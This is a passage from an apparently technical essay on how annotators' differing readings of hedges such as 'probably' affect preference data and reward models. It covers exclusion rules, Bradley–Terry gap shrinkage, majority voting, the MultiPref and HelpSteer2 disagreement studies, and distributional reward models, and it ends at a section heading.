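Most answers with a gap split the annotators into exactly two groups. This happened for 20 of the 80 Japanese answers, 11 each in English and Italian, ten in Hindi, four in French, three in German and one in Chinese. One person differed from all the rest in eight of the 11 English splits and ten of the 11 Italian ones. A lone outlier may have slipped with the slider, so splits with at least two people on each side are better evidence that annotators read the hedge differently. The three in English were "I barely have any confidence in this", "I guess d" and "There's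 a chance this is correct".

Japanese had eight, and the published examples contain two hedges each. One means roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be a", and the other "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Terranova and colleagues think some annotators read the doubled hedge as almost no confidence and others as low to moderate confidence. Politeness may explain part of the split, because Japanese speakers often hedge to avoid sounding too assertive. One annotator could read "I can't assert it" as politeness and another as real doubt. French participants were similarly divided over whether a doctor's "possibly" expressed tact or doubt.

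### Who counts as unreliable

The researchers dropped the six annotators because each had given a high-certainty phrase a lower bound under 40% or a low-certainty phrase an upper bound over 60%.

A rule like this is needed to catch people who set the sliders at random or read the scale upside down. Paid surveys also attract automated submissions. Rathi and colleagues found so many among their Mandarin participants that they asked people to write out a sentence by hand.

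But the rule tests annotators on the same thing the study is meant to measure. A literal reader of "There's a chance this is correct" may reason that any probability above zero is a chance and mark 1 to 100. This reading is defensible, much like the literal reading of "possible", but it breaks the rule. An honest misunderstanding breaks it too. Harris and colleagues overheard a woman in a London park say that she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. She was paying attention, and an annotator who reads the phrase as she did will judge hedged answers by that reading.

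Suppose, for example, that ten attentive people give upper bounds of 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 65 and 75 for a weak hedge. The rule removes the last two people. The average upper bound falls from 44 to 37.5, and the distance between the highest and lowest falls from 55 points to 35. The remaining eight appear to agree more than the ten did. The study also loses the two removed people's readings of every other phrase.

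All six exclusions were in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi, and Hindi lost three of its ten annotators. This may reflect more careless work in those languages, weaker phrases from GPT-5 mini, or real differences in reading. The exclusion rule can't distinguish these causes, partly because it relies on the confidence level the researchers requested from GPT-5 mini. If an answer written as "high" sounds less confident in Hindi, a careful annotator who notices will fail the check. The rule probably didn't create the low Japanese readings of strong phrases, since it removes the people with the lowest readings, so the true gap could be larger than the reported one.

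Checks that don't depend on how people read words would avoid most of this. "I'm 95% sure it's b" leaves little room for interpretation, so an annotator who marks it 10 to 20 is almost certainly not paying attention. Repeating a few answers would expose people who answer at random. Researchers could also publish the results with and without the people they excluded. Rathi and colleagues selected even more strictly when they needed annotators to classify phrases by strength. In each language they tested 15 people and kept the six whose ratings best matched the researchers' own, then used the three who finished fastest. That is reasonable if the aim is a consistent classification, but agreement among those three is weak evidence of how much readers in general agree.

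### Five numbers per sentence

A larger English dataset has the same problem in a more severe form. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdworking site, rate how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. Four language models had written the sentences. Each sentence received five ratings from different people, and each rating was a single number. Three of the published examples, with the ratings in ascending order, are:

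| Sentence | Ratings |
|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 70, 75, 78, 80, 85 |

The ratings for each of the two cautious sentences span 20 points. Nobody rated the last sentence, a plain statement, above 85. Ruth and Daniel both read an unhedged answer as a claim of certainty, but real annotators may not, in which case the gap between a plain answer and a hedged one is smaller than it looks.

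These examples come from a filtered set of ratings. Tao and colleagues picked out the workers who always followed the instruction to give refusals a 0. For each level of confidence, they calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings, then discarded any worker's rating that was more than one standard deviation from the average. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings remained. If the reliable workers' ratings followed a normal curve, about a third of them would fail this test. Since three-quarters of all ratings failed, the other workers must have answered very differently, through carelessness, different readings or both. The final benchmark keeps the 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings and gives each sentence the average of those ratings, so it can't show how widely the original workers disagreed.

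Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is a weakness. They write that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple", and suggest replacing the average with a distribution. But the survey's instructions included an example sentence beginning "I believe" with a score of 60, so a worker who would naturally have answered 30 had already seen a different answer presented as correct.

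## How differing readings change what a reward model learns: a worked example

Like the averages that Tao and colleagues used, a reward model gives each answer one score, however many people judged it. The following example uses illustrative numbers, not measurements, to show what this does to disagreement about hedges.

### Personal differences shrink the gap

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B, one of which contains a hedge, and on average they think A deserves one point more. If they all read the hedge the same way, they would choose A 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. But their readings differ, so each annotator sees a gap of d + sz, where d is the average gap, s is the standard deviation of the gaps across annotators, and z is a standard normal variable that varies by annotator.

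Let d be 1 and s be 1.5. An annotator with z = 1 sees a gap of 2.5 and chooses A 92% of the time. An annotator with z = −1 sees a gap of −0.5 and chooses A 38% of the time. Their gaps average 1, but together they choose A 65% of the time, less than the 73% that a gap of 1 would produce. The logistic curve flattens towards the top, so raising the gap from 1 to 2.5 adds only 19 points to the rate, while lowering it from 1 to −0.5 subtracts 35.

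The pooled rate is the average of σ(d + sz) over all annotators. This average has no exact formula, but textbooks such as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derive a good approximation. The first step replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve Φ, stretched to have the same slope at zero. The logistic curve's slope there is 1/4 and that of Φ(λx) is λ/√(2π), so λ must be √(π/8). An annotator now behaves as if they choose A whenever the gap they see exceeds a random threshold with variance 8/π. The personal differences have variance s², and variances of independent normal terms add up. The last step turns Φ back into a logistic curve:

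$$P(A \text{ preferred}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{8/\pi + s^2}}\right) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Pooled labels therefore imply a gap of d multiplied by 1/√(1 + πs²/8). In the example this factor is 0.73, so A gets about 67% of the choices and the learned gap is 0.73. Numerical integration gives 0.71, so the approximation is close. The calculation could stop at Φ, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) reports that the last step improves accuracy, as it does here.

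Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces this smaller gap because the fit matches the pooled preference rates as closely as the scores allow, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The smaller gap still gives the right forecast, 67%, for an annotator picked at random. But it could also come from a population that agrees perfectly and sees little difference between the answers, or from one that sees an average gap of 2 and is much more divided (s = 4.1). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

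The formula also assumes that the personal terms average out to zero. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, defend a similar assumption by pointing to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The comparison fits hedges a little less well, because "probably" has no true value for readings to scatter around, and base rates or politeness can push many people's readings in the same direction.

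*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested a simpler case of this shrinkage in real reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs before training. With 10% of pairs swapped, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gaps between scores shrank much more. A model with 86 million parameters lost half of its average gap when 16% of pairs were swapped, and one with 2 billion parameters did so when 33% were. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap should halve by the time 25% of pairs are swapped, so the larger model kept more of its gap than the formula predicts.

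This supports the direction of the effect, but random swaps are not the same as personal readings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) fits the formula less well. Its reward models gave similar gaps to pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every individual label. A likely reason is that a network is trained on only a few labels per pair and has to predict from the text which pairs will divide people. The formula describes the gap that a large number of labels would justify, and a network may well learn a bigger one.

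Developers could easily miss the shrinkage, because they usually test whether a reward model ranks two answers correctly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), 25% random label noise lowered a model's average accuracy on one standard benchmark only from 0.843 to 0.804.

### A majority vote hides the split

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict. If three independent annotators each prefer A with probability q, the chance that A wins the vote is

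$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

With q at 67%, A wins about 75% of votes, which implies a gap of about 1.10, so the learned gap has gone from too small to slightly too large. With five annotators, the gap would be about 1.40. Anyone who sees only the voted labels will find a fairly solid preference for A and can't tell that a third of the individual choices went to B.

The vote inflates the gap that the individual labels imply, whatever the reason for the disagreement. The result of 1.10 is near the true gap of 1 by coincidence, so it is not evidence that voting corrects the error. If s were 3 instead of 1.5, the vote of three would imply a gap of about 0.7.

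Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) work out the general case in *How many labelers do you have?* In their model, majority labels inflate the learned scores roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labellers. Training on every individual label gives scores of the right size, provided the formula for how people choose is correct. If it isn't, majority labels are safer for finding the right order, because the ranking keeps improving as labellers are added, whereas the ranking learned from individual labels stops improving. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the Bradley–Terry formula is certainly not correct for a population of Ruths and Daniels. But Cheng and colleagues assume that all labellers share one underlying ranking and differ only in how noisily they apply it, which isn't true of Ruth and Daniel.

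### When spread favours the plain statement

So far, spread has only made A's lead smaller. It can also count against the hedge itself. Suppose annotators know whether each claim turned out to be true, and judge an answer by its squared error: the squared distance between the probability they take it to convey and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a share p of the claims is true and annotators read the hedge with mean m and variance v, the average cost of the hedged answers is

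$$p(1-p) + (m-p)^2 + v$$

The first term comes from the outcome being unpredictable, and no choice of words can reduce it. The second is the error in the annotators' average reading, and the third is the spread of their readings. The formula holds if the readings don't depend on the outcome, because the cross terms then average to zero.

Compare a hedge that annotators read correctly on average with a plain statement that they all read as 95%.

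| Share of claims true | Answer | Unpredictability | Error in average reading | Spread | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Hedge (mean 0.70, standard deviation 0.15) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2325 |
| 70% | Plain statement | 0.21 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |
| 90% | Hedge (mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.10) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 90% | Plain statement | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0925 |

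The hedge scores better when 70% of the claims are true, and the plain statement scores better when 90% are, although the average reading of the hedge is correct in both cases. When nearly all the claims are true, the plain statement is only slightly overconfident, while individual readings of the hedge are still too high or too low. A hedge with the right average scores better only if the standard deviation of its readings is smaller than the plain statement's error, 0.95 − p. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it scores worse when between 85% and 95% of the claims are true.

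The result at 90% disappears if readings of the plain statement have a standard deviation of about 9 points or more, and real readers do differ over plain statements. People also tend to agree more closely about phrases near the ends of the scale, so a spread of 10 points may be too wide for a hedge that means 90%.

A more serious problem is that a preference label records which answer an annotator chose, but not how much better it was. Suppose annotators know whether each claim is true. If it is true, the plain statement is closer to the outcome for anyone who reads the hedge as less than 95%. If it is false, the hedge is closer. At p = 0.7, these annotators would choose the plain statement in about 70% of pairs, even though the hedge has a lower squared error on average. For a reader who takes the hedge to mean 70%, its error is slightly larger than the plain statement's when the claim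 is true (0.09 against 0.0025) and much smaller when the claim is false (0.49 against 0.90). The table would predict the labels only if annotators rated answers on a scale, or if they were hesitant enough for their chance of choosing an answer to rise in proportion to its advantage.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the same problem using the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly. Preference training teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, because each label counts equally however much is at stake for the user. The paper proves that, in general, it is impossible to tell from comparisons alone which answer has the higher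 average value.

Annotators who know how likely the claim is, but not how it turned out, instead choose the answer whose confidence is closest to that probability, as Ruth and Daniel did with 85%. For a claim with a 90% chance of being true, they will choose the hedge only if they read it as between 85% and 95%. If readings follow a normal curve with mean 90% and standard deviation 10 points, 38% of annotators will choose the hedge and 62% the plain statement. Although none of them dislikes hedges and their average reading matches the claim's probability, the reward model will score the plain wording about half a point higher. Strong optimisation can turn a lead of that size into a habit of rarely hedging. For a 70% claim, with readings centred on 70% and a standard deviation of 15 points, 90% of annotators would choose the hedge.

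So the spread in readings can by itself create a preference for plain statements, but only when a claim is nearly certain, not when it is likely to be wrong.

### When more labels don't help

However many pairs Daniel labels, his reading of "probably" stays the same, so his extra labels tell the developer nothing about other readers. With k annotators who each label n pairs, the variance of the average personal term is

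$$\frac{b^2}{k} + \frac{w^2}{kn}$$

where b is the standard deviation of lasting differences between people, and w that of momentary changes within one person. More pairs reduce only the second part.

Suppose all of the spread in the first example is lasting, so that b = 1.5. With three annotators, their average personal term has a standard deviation of 0.87, however many pairs they label. In about one in eight such panels, the average gap is negative and the developer learns that B is better. With 30 annotators, the standard deviation is 0.27 and this almost never happens.

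Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found an extreme case when they audited their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Three Bangla speakers had rated how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. The usual statistical test, which treats the three raters as the only ones of interest, showed highly significant differences between the models. A test that treats them as a sample of possible raters showed none. The researchers calculated that a conventionally reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that three could not produce one however many sentences they rated. People probably differ less over hedging words than over emojis, so preference data on hedges may need fewer than 27 annotators, but the number can be calculated the same way.

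The emoji study also shows how individual raters' habits can bias a panel's ranking. For each extra emoji, one rater gave about a third of a point more on a five-point scale, another gave less than a tenth of a point more, and the third gave no clear bonus. When averaged, these bonuses were enough to make the ranking closely follow the number of emojis. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to favour emojis because they are visible in the answer, as is the word "probably". If most of the labels on hedged answers come from a few annotators who take "probably" to mean a low probability, the reward model can learn to penalise the word.

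Methods that correct for random errors may not help with this. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depended on answer length. When at least 20% of labels were flipped based on length, a training method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation.

A large and varied pool of annotators solves most of the problem, but not all of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks answers by their average value if personal differences follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. Hedged answers probably break this condition, since people differ more over "probably" than over a plain statement. Suppose a hedged answer is worth 2.1 points on average, a plain one 2 and a poor one 0, and that annotators compare each pair equally often. Suppose also that personal differences,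 with s = 1.5, affect only comparisons that involve the hedged answer.

| Answer | Average value | Wins against the other good answer | Wins against the poor answer | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 2.1 | 52% | 82% | 67% |
| Plain | 2.0 | 48% | 88% | 68% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned scores follow the last column, so the plain answer gets the higher score. This would be true even with infinitely many annotators. But the effect is small, and it reverses the order of two answers only when they are nearly equal in value.

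Some disagreement in preference labels comes from annotators' lasting habits, and some from momentary changes in their judgement. Evidence about hedges is lacking, but *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, and found that stable habits of individual annotators mattered more than the difficulty of the items. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their preference judgements after three days. When they had called an answer only slightly better, their judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of their tests. A choice between "Columbus was born in Genoa" and the same sentence with "probably" is likely to be a slight preference, so it may be similarly inconsistent.

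### Reading or taste?

Daniel chooses the plain answer about Columbus because he reads "probably" as 55%. Another annotator, Miriam, reads it as 85%, as Ruth does, but dislikes hedges. Both believe the claim has an 85% chance of being true, and both take the plain answer to mean 100%. Daniel's squared error is 0.09 for the hedge and 0.0225 for the plain answer. Miriam's squared error for the hedge is 0, but if her dislike adds a penalty of 0.09, her two totals are the same as his, and no number of labels on this pair could distinguish the two annotators.

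Other claims might show the difference between Daniel and Miriam. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, Daniel's penalty is 0.0225 for the hedge and 0.09 for the plain answer, so he switches to the hedge. Miriam's penalties are 0.1125 and 0.09, so she stays with the plain answer. A researcher could use such differences to tell whether an annotator reads hedges differently or dislikes them, but would have to know what each annotator believes about every claim and assume that Miriam dislikes hedges equally on every topic. If her dislike can vary from claim to claim, her choices can match Daniel's on every claim.

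Ordinary preference datasets support even weaker conclusions. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous labels reveal the average preference, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many people would rather not have chosen. An even split, for example, would look the same whether everyone chose at random, half the annotators firmly preferred each answer, or everyone wanted to call it a tie.

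Repeated labels from the same people help with the first of these. In the example with d = 1 and s = 1.5, two different annotators disagree about 44% of the time, while one annotator who judges the same pair twice gives different answers about 32% of the time. The two rates would be equal if everyone saw the same gap, so the 12-point difference measures the lasting disagreement between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows that standard methods can't use anonymous data to estimate how much people's score gaps vary, but can estimate this if the developer knows which pairs of labels came from the same person.

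Many datasets don't allow even this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in PRISM only one participant judged each conversation, and that HelpSteer2, another public dataset, has no annotator identities. Repeats would not distinguish Daniel from Miriam anyway, because her taste is as stable as his reading.

It is probably safer to ask annotators what probability "probably" conveys before they choose than to ask them to explain their choices afterwards, since beforehand they have no choice to defend. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had picked a heavily hedged answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the unhedged alternative, the participant praised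 it as "specific and accurate". That explanation would suggest a preference for plain statements, even though the participant had just chosen the hedged answer.

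## Disagreement among annotators in two public preference datasets

Most public preference datasets give only one label per pair, which hides how often annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* uses the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose publishers had previously released only combined labels.

### How often annotators split

Four people judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs of answers. They chose the better answer or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators each. They scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without comparing the answers directly. The researchers then subtracted one score from the other, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. In total, MultiPref had 189 annotators and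 HelpSteer2 had roughly 1,000.

The researchers called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Leaving out slight preferences makes sense for a study of serious disagreement, but it probably removes many disagreements about hedges. If Ruth and Daniel choose opposite answers about Columbus and both call the difference slight, the study doesn't count their disagreement. Such splits could be common. In the earlier example of a claim with a 90% chance of being true, differences in reading led 62% of annotators to choose the plain statement and 38% to choose the hedge. Four annotators drawn from that population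 would all agree on only 17% of pairs.

To measure agreement, the researchers used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Disagreement is measured as the squared distance between two labels, so "A is much better" against "B is much better" counts far more than "A is much better" against "A is slightly better". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means that annotators disagreed 73% and 61% as much, respectively, as they would have if their labels had been shuffled. That is poor agreement by most standards. The original version of HelpSteer2 doesn't show all of this disagreement, because its publishers removed the pairs on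 which annotators disagreed most.

### Ten causes, and no mention of hedges

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently.

| Cause | What the annotators seem to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
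| Task underspecification | Which interpretation of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a risky question deserves an answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should decline a task as impossible | 4% | 4% |
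| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, and how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. The researchers conclude that over 75% of disagreements reflect individual tastes and similar factors rather than annotator mistakes.

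Several of the categories could contain disagreements about hedges. Verbosity is an obvious candidate, since hedges make answers longer. In the example for that category, somebody asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word list of considerations. The other is 53 words long and starts with "This ultimately depends on the individual's personal preference". An annotator who rejects the short answer may want more detail or may find it evasive. In the example for capabilities, one answer calls a garbled sum impossible to evaluate and the other offers "one possible interpretation". The errors category could also contain disagreements about hedges, because cautious wording may affect whether an annotator marks a claim as wrong.

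This study does not show how much disagreement comes from hedges. The researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers, without asking the annotators. If an annotator marked an answer down because they took "probably" to mean a low probability, this would look like a dislike of caution, and a researcher would reasonably classify it as a difference in taste. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The samples were small as well. If hedges caused 2% of the disagreements, a sample of 100 would contain about two examples, hardly enough to suggest a category.

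The direct test would be to ask the same annotators what a hedge conveys to them and which answer they prefer. No published study appears to have done this. Tao and colleagues collected five readings of each sentence but did not ask which answers people preferred. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain preferences but no record of how annotators interpreted the hedges.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is the closest attempt to study how annotators make their choices. The researchers blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair, and the software recorded how long the mouse rested on each word. Participants reread something in 54% of trials, most often the answer they eventually chose. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, and long reading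 times with lower agreement.

Such recordings could show whether Daniel noticed the word "probably", but not what probability he took it to convey. Participants also gave a reason for each choice from a list of "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other". Daniel and Ruth would presumably both pick "More Accurate". The recordings do point to another source of disagreement. Participants tended to skip the later parts of answers, so some may never see a hedge in the last sentence.

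### Reward models don't notice the split

A reward model that has learned from annotators' disagreements should predict a weaker preference on pairs that divide annotators. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter language model, and evaluating them on 500 new pairs. For each pair, the study used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability that an annotator would choose the higher-scoring answer.

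When the model was trained on majority labels from MultiPref, this probability averaged 0.79 for pairs on which annotators agreed and 0.80 for pairs on which they diverged. It was still 0.66 for pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Such a result might be expected, since majority labels don't record how annotators split. Training on all the individual labels made the model less decisive in general (0.67 for agreed pairs), but no better at distinguishing agreed pairs from diverging ones.

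AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a random diverging pair has a smaller difference in reward than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model trained on majority labels got 0.458 and the one trained on individual labels got 0.438, both slightly worse than chance. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, got 0.494 and 0.400, so size alone doesn't make a model able to identify diverging pairs.

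Replacing human annotators with a language model doesn't solve this problem either. A language model comparing the answers in MultiPref picked a winner about as often when the annotators' preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

### Predicting a spread as well as an average

The researchers' remedy is a reward model that outputs two numbers for each answer, an average reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The idea is that each annotator's reward for an answer is a draw from a normal distribution with that average and spread. The difference between the rewards for A and B then has an average of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

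$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where ρ allows for the fact that an annotator who likes one answer will tend to like a similar one. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant preference. The model can therefore predict what share of annotators will give each label, and training brings these predictions closer to the real shares.

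Suppose A leads by one point on average in each of two pairs, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 in one and 2 in the other.

| Standard deviation | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

An ordinary reward model can only represent the second pattern as a smaller lead for A. This model can keep A's lead at one point and predict a larger spread.

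On MultiPref, the new model raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615 and picked the preferred answer about as often as before (66.4% of the time, against 66.3%). An AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one example where annotators disagreed and one where they didn't, the model still ranks the two wrongly nearly four times in ten. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648. An earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which *Diverging Preferences* tested for comparison, ignores ties and the strength of preferences. It reached only 0.549 on MultiPref, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%. The newer method probably works in large part because it uses the difference between slight and significant preferences, which developers often discard.

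Fang and colleagues point out that the scale of such models can't be determined from choices between answers alone. Without labels for how strong each preference is, the chance that A wins depends only on the average lead divided by the combined standard deviation. A lead of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84%, and so does a lead of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Doubling every average and every standard deviation therefore changes none of the predictions.

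Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual answers: whether the answer is above a low bar, and whether it is above a high one. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two bars, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares of judges who put the answer above each bar. The spread s and the average r follow from two equations:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

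For example, suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of judges place a hedged answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average and the spread are both 1. If 98% of judges place a plain answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one, z₁ is about 2 and z₂ is still 0, so the average is again 1 but the spread is only about 0.5. On average, the judges value the two answers equally, but they disagree more about the hedged one.

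Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on a standard test called RewardBench was 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the anchored versions scored lower than the ordinary model, at 58.2% against 59.3%. The ordinary model also didn't have the extra labels, so part of the gain on RewardBench may come from the external judge's information about good answers and not from modelling the spread. When answers contain hedges, anchors from a language model also reflect how that model interprets words like "probably".

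Using the predicted spread to select answers could put hedged ones at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues got better results when they selected answers by a low quantile of the predicted reward instead of its average. This rule penalises answers that people disagree about. Suppose a hedged answer has an average of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a plain one has an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the 10% quantile, the hedged answer scores 0.2 and the plain one 1.4. If people disagree more about what hedges mean than about plain statements, the rule would favour plain statements even where the average annotator slightly prefers the hedge. Nobody seems to have tested this.

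### Are the labels preferences at all?

Models of spread rest on the assumption that each label expresses a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. If some labels don't, better methods of averaging them or representing their diversity only reproduce the measurement error more accurately.

Researchers looked for cases in which one annotator had scored nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 (36%). Some of the PluriHarms prompts were only similar in meaning, so the second figure overstates how often people changed their minds about the same content. But even among prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of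 the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, identical answers to identical prompts received scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, where the annotator had no real opinion to report. For example, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Hedged answers seem likely to cause the same inconsistency, since "probably" can strike the same reader as honest one day and unhelpful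 the next.

Inconsistency also affected the overall verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, since careful people might just be stricter. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

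### Where a misread hedge belongs

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers are too quick to treat disagreement as error, and that most of it reflects real differences in what people value. They say that preserving these differences in datasets should be an end in itself, or *Selbstzweck* in German. They cite the finding that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are pure annotation errors, and call on publishers to release every annotator's labels.

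This describes Miriam well, who simply dislikes hedges. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar case, in which people like cautious answers when safety is at stake but dislike them in casual conversation. Treating such tastes as noise would lose something users care about.

That description fits Daniel poorly, because he and Ruth both want an answer whose confidence matches the evidence. Suppose a developer respects his choice about Columbus as a matter of taste and gives him a personalised model that never hedges. When a claim has only a 70% chance of being true, the model will state it plainly, although Daniel would have chosen the hedge. So when someone misreads a hedge, the view that measurement comes first is the better guide.

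Even so, a misread hedge differs from an ordinary measurement error. Xu and colleagues count misunderstood instructions as errors, but Daniel understood his instructions, and 55% is not a wrong reading of "probably". *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Daniel learned his reading of "probably" from experience, so his label might count as signal. But the label contains information about his vocabulary, and a reward model will treat it as information about which answer is better.

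*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines disagreement differently. Its reward model also predicts a distribution, which is meant to capture cases where annotators rank two answers in the same order but rate them differently. For instance, one annotator might call them good and normal, and another good and bad. Ruth and Daniel rank the answers in opposite orders, so their disagreement falls outside that definition too.

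The call to release individual labels is useful whichever view is right, because a developer with only the combined label on Columbus can't tell which annotators to ask about it.

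## How cautious wording affects annotators' verdicts

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain hedges only where a model happened to write them, so they can't show how annotators would have judged the same answers in another tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone by giving language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive. They then compared the errors that annotators reported with those the researchers found themselves.

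### Errors in a confident tone

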